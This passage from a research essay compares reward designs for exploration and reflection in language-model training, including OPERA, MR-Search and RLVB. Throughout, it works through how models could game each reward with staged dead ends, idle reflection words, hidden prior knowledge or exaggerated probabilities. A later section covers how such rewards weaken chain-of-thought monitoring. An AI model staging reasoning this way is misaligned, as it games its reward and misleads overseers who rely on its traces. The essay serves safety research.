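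On five sets of mathematics problems, the model averaged 80.4% before this training. Training with an ordinary length reward lowered that to 76.9%, and on GSM8K the average gap between reflection words grew from 105 tokens to 814. With the penalty and a length reward that applied only to right answers, accuracy was 82.1% and responses were 28% shorter than the original model's. That comparison changes two rewards at once, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their reflection reward "indiscriminately encourages reflection".

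They also trained a small model to find the first point in a trace where the right answer appears. Their method cuts the trace there, has the main model answer from that point, and trains on both the long and short versions. The length reward favours the short version, which discourages the model from reasoning past the cut. If the cut turns a right answer into a wrong one, they discard the short version.

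This is a rough causal test, because training discourages the late text only when the answer stays the same without it. Passages that fix a wrong answer are protected, but valid checks that confirm a right one are discouraged because they leave it unchanged. A staged dead end that comes before the first right answer is not cut. With both additions, responses were 36% shorter than the original model's and accuracy was 80.7%.

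### Paying for the recovery but not charging for the drop

Counting words ignores whether a reflection helped. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, tried to measure that in creative writing, where no single answer is right but the training data include a reference response for each task. After every step of the trace, they calculate how probable the model finds the reference. A step counts as a productive reflection if it contains a reflection word and raises that probability. The reward for n productive reflections is:

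R_self = tanh(n/2)

The tanh function rises from 0 towards 1 and flattens as n grows. The full reward for a writing task is:

R = 0.3 × R_rank + 0.7 × R_self

R_rank is the share of the other attempts in the group that leave the reference less probable, given the whole trace and response.

Neither formula penalizes a step that makes the reference less probable. Suppose the task is a sad story about a lighthouse. The model proposes a comedy about seagulls, which lowers the probability of the reference, then writes "wait, it should be sad", which restores it. The model gets credit for one productive reflection, although the reference is no more probable than it was at the start.

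One such recovery earns 0.32, two earn 0.53, three earn 0.63 and four earn 0.67. Ranking first in the group rather than last adds only 0.30, so a last-ranked attempt with one staged recovery would outscore a first-ranked attempt that needed no reflection.

The rise in probability can also be tiny. If an idle "wait" raised the probability by chance half the time, four of them would earn about 0.48 on average.

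Jiang and colleagues anticipate that a model might claim to be thinking hard just to earn reward, and they rely on the flattening curve and the link to the reference to prevent this. The curve limits the gains, but the link is weak as long as drops are not penalized. If the reward were based on the net change over the whole trace, as in potential-based shaping, a model would gain nothing from a drop and recovery.

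Training with the full reward raised Qwen3-8B's average across six scores on five benchmarks from 55.2 to 57.2. On one creative-writing test, the model scored 71.9 before reinforcement learning, 72.9 with the full reward and 68.6 with the reflection reward alone. Jiang and colleagues warn that without the ranking term, the model "may optimize for the appearance of reasoning". The lower score is consistent with that warning but doesn't prove it. Their main run also lasted only 26 training steps, while the step inflation that Rahman and colleagues saw grew over hundreds of training steps.

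### Exploration that has to help the agent succeed

Agents that use phones, computers or websites can explore by opening a page, so the environment supplies some of the evidence. Telling them to explore isn't enough. In *Learning to Explore*, Hua, Yue and Ren (2026) found that adding naive exploration lowered the success rate in eight of the 12 combinations of model and training method they tested on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks.

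In their own method, exploration-aware policy optimisation, the agent writes an exploration plan e and a memory m alongside each action. The exploration reward is:

R_explore = max{q(e, m | s), γ² × q(e, [m, s′] | s)}

Here, s is the current state, such as the screen the agent sees, and s′ is the state that its action reveals. The function q is a learned estimate of how likely that plan and memory are among successful runs from s. The discount γ is squared because the agent needs one step to gather information and another to use it.

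If γ is 0.9 and the agent's current memory scores 0.5, a look that raises the score to 0.6 is worth 0.49 after the discount, so the maximum stays at 0.5, as if the agent had learned nothing. A look that raises the score to 0.8 is worth 0.65, which becomes the new maximum. An empty look earns no extra credit, and describing a look without taking it reveals no new state.

Staging is still possible because the reward depends on the written memory, not on all the information available to the model. An agent that already has information about what the settings page contains could leave it out of the written memory, open the page, and earn credit for discovering it.

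The reward also favours common plans. Suppose 10% of runs from a given state use a standard plan and half of those succeed, while 1% use an unusual plan and all of those succeed. The standard plan is then five times as common among successful runs, so it gets five times the score, even though the unusual plan succeeds twice as often. In research, this reward could train an agent to repeat the usual preliminary checks and avoid original ones.

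An 8-billion-parameter model reached 82.1% on AndroidWorld, compared with 61.8% for the best rival training method. Removing the exploration reward lowered performance in all four test environments. The amount of exploration rose early in training and then levelled off, which Hua and colleagues interpret as the agent learning when to explore. But the measure would also level off if the agent had settled into staging a constant amount of exploration.

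### Letting later attempts pay for earlier ones

Another option is to give no reward for the exploration at all and wait to see whether it leads anywhere. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, trained a search agent called MR-Search that answers a question, writes a reflection and tries again. No grader scores the reflection. The advantage for attempt n adds up the results from that attempt onwards:

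A_n = Σ m_k × r_k, for k from n to the last attempt

Here r_k is the score for the kth answer minus the average score of the other runs at the same attempt. The weight m_k is normally 1, so every answer counts. In an optional version, m_k is 0 for attempts set aside for exploration.

With two attempts, a run that is right both times scores 2 by default, before subtracting the averages. A run that is wrong and then right scores 1, so deliberately getting the first answer wrong lowers the reward. If the first attempt is set aside for exploration and not scored, both runs score 1, and staging a dead end in that attempt doesn't change the score. But a model that already knows the answer could fill the attempt with needless searches, and training would still reinforce them if the later answer was right.

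The default method averaged 46.0% on seven question sets, compared with 42.1% for a standard search agent trained only on final answers. When Xiao and colleagues stopped later results from counting towards earlier attempts, the average fell to 43.8%, which suggests delayed credit helped. On ASearcher, a set of questions that need long searches, the optional version scored 43.2% and the default scored 41.3%. The optional version did worse on the other seven sets, so free exploration may be worthwhile only when a task needs a lot of exploration.

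The same principle can apply within one trace. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewarding progress. If forced answering measures that progress and drops are subtracted from the reward, the reward works like potential-based shaping, and staged dead ends earn nothing. But the model's own early answers set the starting point, so training could make those answers worse and leave more progress to reward.

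### Scoring what the agent does

Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, reward agents for gathering evidence before they answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB), uses simulated puzzles in which a program can calculate the exact probability of every possible answer, given the evidence so far. The reward is:

R = log π*(u | b)

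Here b is that set of probabilities, called the posterior, and u is the agent's action. The teacher policy π* looks ahead from b and gives each action a probability.

In one puzzle, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent has lifted two without finding it, so it must be under cup 2 or cup 4. Lifting cup 2 earns a reward of 0.00. Naming cup 4 earns −7.42 whether or not the cylinder is there, so the agent isn't rewarded for a lucky guess.

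Before acting, the agent also writes which answers it still considers possible. The main version of the reward ignores that line, so staged doubt there earns no reward. Sin and colleagues also tried scoring the line against the posterior. The table shows the percentage accuracy of one 4-billion-parameter model on games like those in training (HiddenGames) and on two unfamiliar benchmarks.

| Reward | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
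|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 24.5 | 18.2 | 34.0 |
| Action | 35.3 | 23.9 | 55.5 |
| Action and stated belief | 35.9 | 21.7 | 45.8 |
| Stated belief | 24.6 | 14.6 | 19.7 |

Rewarding only accurate statements of belief left the agent no better at the games and worse at everything else. The comparison is small, and the last run lacked a filter that the others used, but it is the most direct evidence here for rewarding actions over words.

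Across three models and three benchmarks, the main version raised average accuracy from 25.6% to 42.7%. The share of answers that agents gave too early fell from 76–87%, depending on the model, to 44–46%.

However, the reward barely penalizes padding, since an unnecessary step after the evidence is sufficient reduces it only by a small time discount. On HiddenGames, training with this reward made agents search longer but not more effectively. Trained agents took about eight steps, compared with two or three for untrained ones, and gathered evidence about as fast as if they had chosen steps at random. Two of the models also failed to answer in about 9% of all episodes, up from about 1%.

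### Reward or audit?

The tests researchers use to detect idle steps could also serve as rewards, but training against a test can teach a model just to pass it. Some would even favour staging from the start. The True-Thinking Score measures how strongly a step moves the answer in either direction, so a staged error that moved the model away from its answer would score well, and so would the correction. Rewarding changes in a probe's reading would similarly reward a model for wavering.

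Planted errors are harder to exploit. A tester changes an earlier step, lets the model continue, and sees whether it finds the mistake. Some traces must stay unaltered, or the model could do well by doubting everything. A suitable score is:

score = share of planted errors corrected − share of sound answers spoiled

A model that corrects 60 of 100 planted errors and wrongly changes 5 of 100 correct answers scores 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. A model that reconsiders for show but always keeps the existing answer scores 0, as does one that changes every answer.

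But the planted errors need to resemble the model's own mistakes. Tsui found that models were much worse at catching errors they had made themselves, even when those errors appeared to come from a user. A model trained on planted errors might learn to recognise the tester's style of mistake.

These methods are therefore safer as audits than as part of the reward. A developer could run them on a sample of traces before and after starting to credit exploration.

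### A grader has to read the trace

Exploration credit also conflicts with a safety practice in which some developers use monitors to read reasoning traces for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as deception. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) cautions that monitorability may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

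Rewarding exploration in a trace usually requires a grader that reads the trace. If training has rewarded second thoughts and an agent writes "Wait, am I allowed to delete this file?", a monitor can't tell whether the line reflects a real concern or a habit that earned reward.

OpenAI has treated grading of the chain of thought as a fault to repair. It avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning so that traces stay useful for monitoring, according to *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, CommunityOne's repost of the company's announcement. OpenAI found a limited amount of accidental grading that affected released models, fixed the reward pathways involved, and found no clear evidence that monitorability had degraded. Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis in an outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during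 RL"*.

Those findings are reassuring about limited accidents, but exploration credit would be deliberate, could apply to every question, and would reward the doubts and rejected options that a monitor might look for. OpenAI also reports that reinforcement learning at current frontier scales doesn't appear to meaningfully degrade monitorability, but that is not a test of rewarding exploration.

MR-Search and the main version of RLVB avoid most of this conflict because no grader scores what the agent says about its exploration. Both methods still shape the text indirectly, since training reinforces whatever the model wrote before a successful action. RLVB also includes a small reward for shorter reasoning.

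In research tasks, a developer could reward an agent's actions and its entries in the research record, but leave its reasoning trace ungraded. Suppose an agent reasons that the thermometer at Station 7 agrees with its neighbours, then records a 40% chance that it is faulty. The trace would expose the staged dead end, and the agent would have less reason to disguise it in the trace because training didn't grade that text.

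### When no reference answer exists

Most of these designs need a way to recognise success. Deng and colleagues' penalty needs no answer key because it only counts words, but that also means it can't distinguish real exploration from staging. Jiang and colleagues' method needs a reference response. Exploration-aware policy optimisation and MR-Search need a signal of success. In some projects a measured result could supply that signal, as the provisional score did for MIRA's planner.

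RLVB needs a simulator during training but not afterwards. On the RoboQuest tasks, set in simulated kitchens where no exact posterior is available, the 4-billion-parameter model still improved from 28.4% to 61.2% after its full training. Agents might likewise learn to keep testing while several explanations remain by training on artificial research problems, then do the same in real research. That would be a much larger step than going from puzzles to simulated kitchens.

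A grader can also score the agent's predictions against experimental results, even when nobody knows the answer to the research question. Suppose the agent privately thinks the refit without Station 7 has a 2% chance of reducing the error, but writes 40% to make the test look worthwhile. One standard penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the error falls and 0 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is about 0.02 for writing 2% and about 0.16 for writing 40%. The agent therefore has a reason to report its real estimate, the one entry in the thermometer record that nobody could check.

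But an agent could avoid the penalty by running only experiments with obvious results. A bonus for changing its mind would discourage that, but it would also bring back some of the incentive to stage exploration. If the bonus is 0.3 times the change in belief, small exaggerations would still increase the total reward. Overstating a probability by 15 percentage points adds about 0.045 to the bonus and only 0.0225 to the penalty. Larger exaggerations would reduce the reward, since overstating the probability by 38 points adds about 0.11 to the bonus and 0.14 to the penalty.

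The table compares the designs, including the two that use planted errors and scored predictions.

| Design | What staging earns | Does the reward depend on the trace? | Can it work without a reference answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for few reflection words (Deng and colleagues) | Relief from the penalty, then nothing | Yes, it counts words | Yes, but it can't identify real exploration |
| Reflections that favour the reference (Jiang and colleagues) | 0.32 for one staged recovery, rising towards 0.70 | Yes | No |
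| Exploration linked to success (Hua and colleagues) | No extra credit for an empty look, but some for rediscovering a known fact | Only on the written plan and memory | Only with another measure of success |
| Credit from later attempts (Xiao and colleagues) | Nothing, and no loss in an exploration attempt | No | Only with another measure of success |
| Progress towards the answer (Qu and colleagues) | Nothing, if drops count as losses | Yes, through its effect on the answer | No |
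| Actions scored against the evidence (Sin and colleagues) | Nothing for stated doubt, and a very small loss for extra steps | Only on its length | Only after training in a simulator |
| Planted errors | Nothing for a check that can't fail | Yes, unless it serves only as an audit | Yes, the tester knows the errors |
| Scored predictions | A loss for large exaggerations, but a gain for small ones if changes of mind earn a bonus | No, it uses the research record | Yes, if experiments give clear results |
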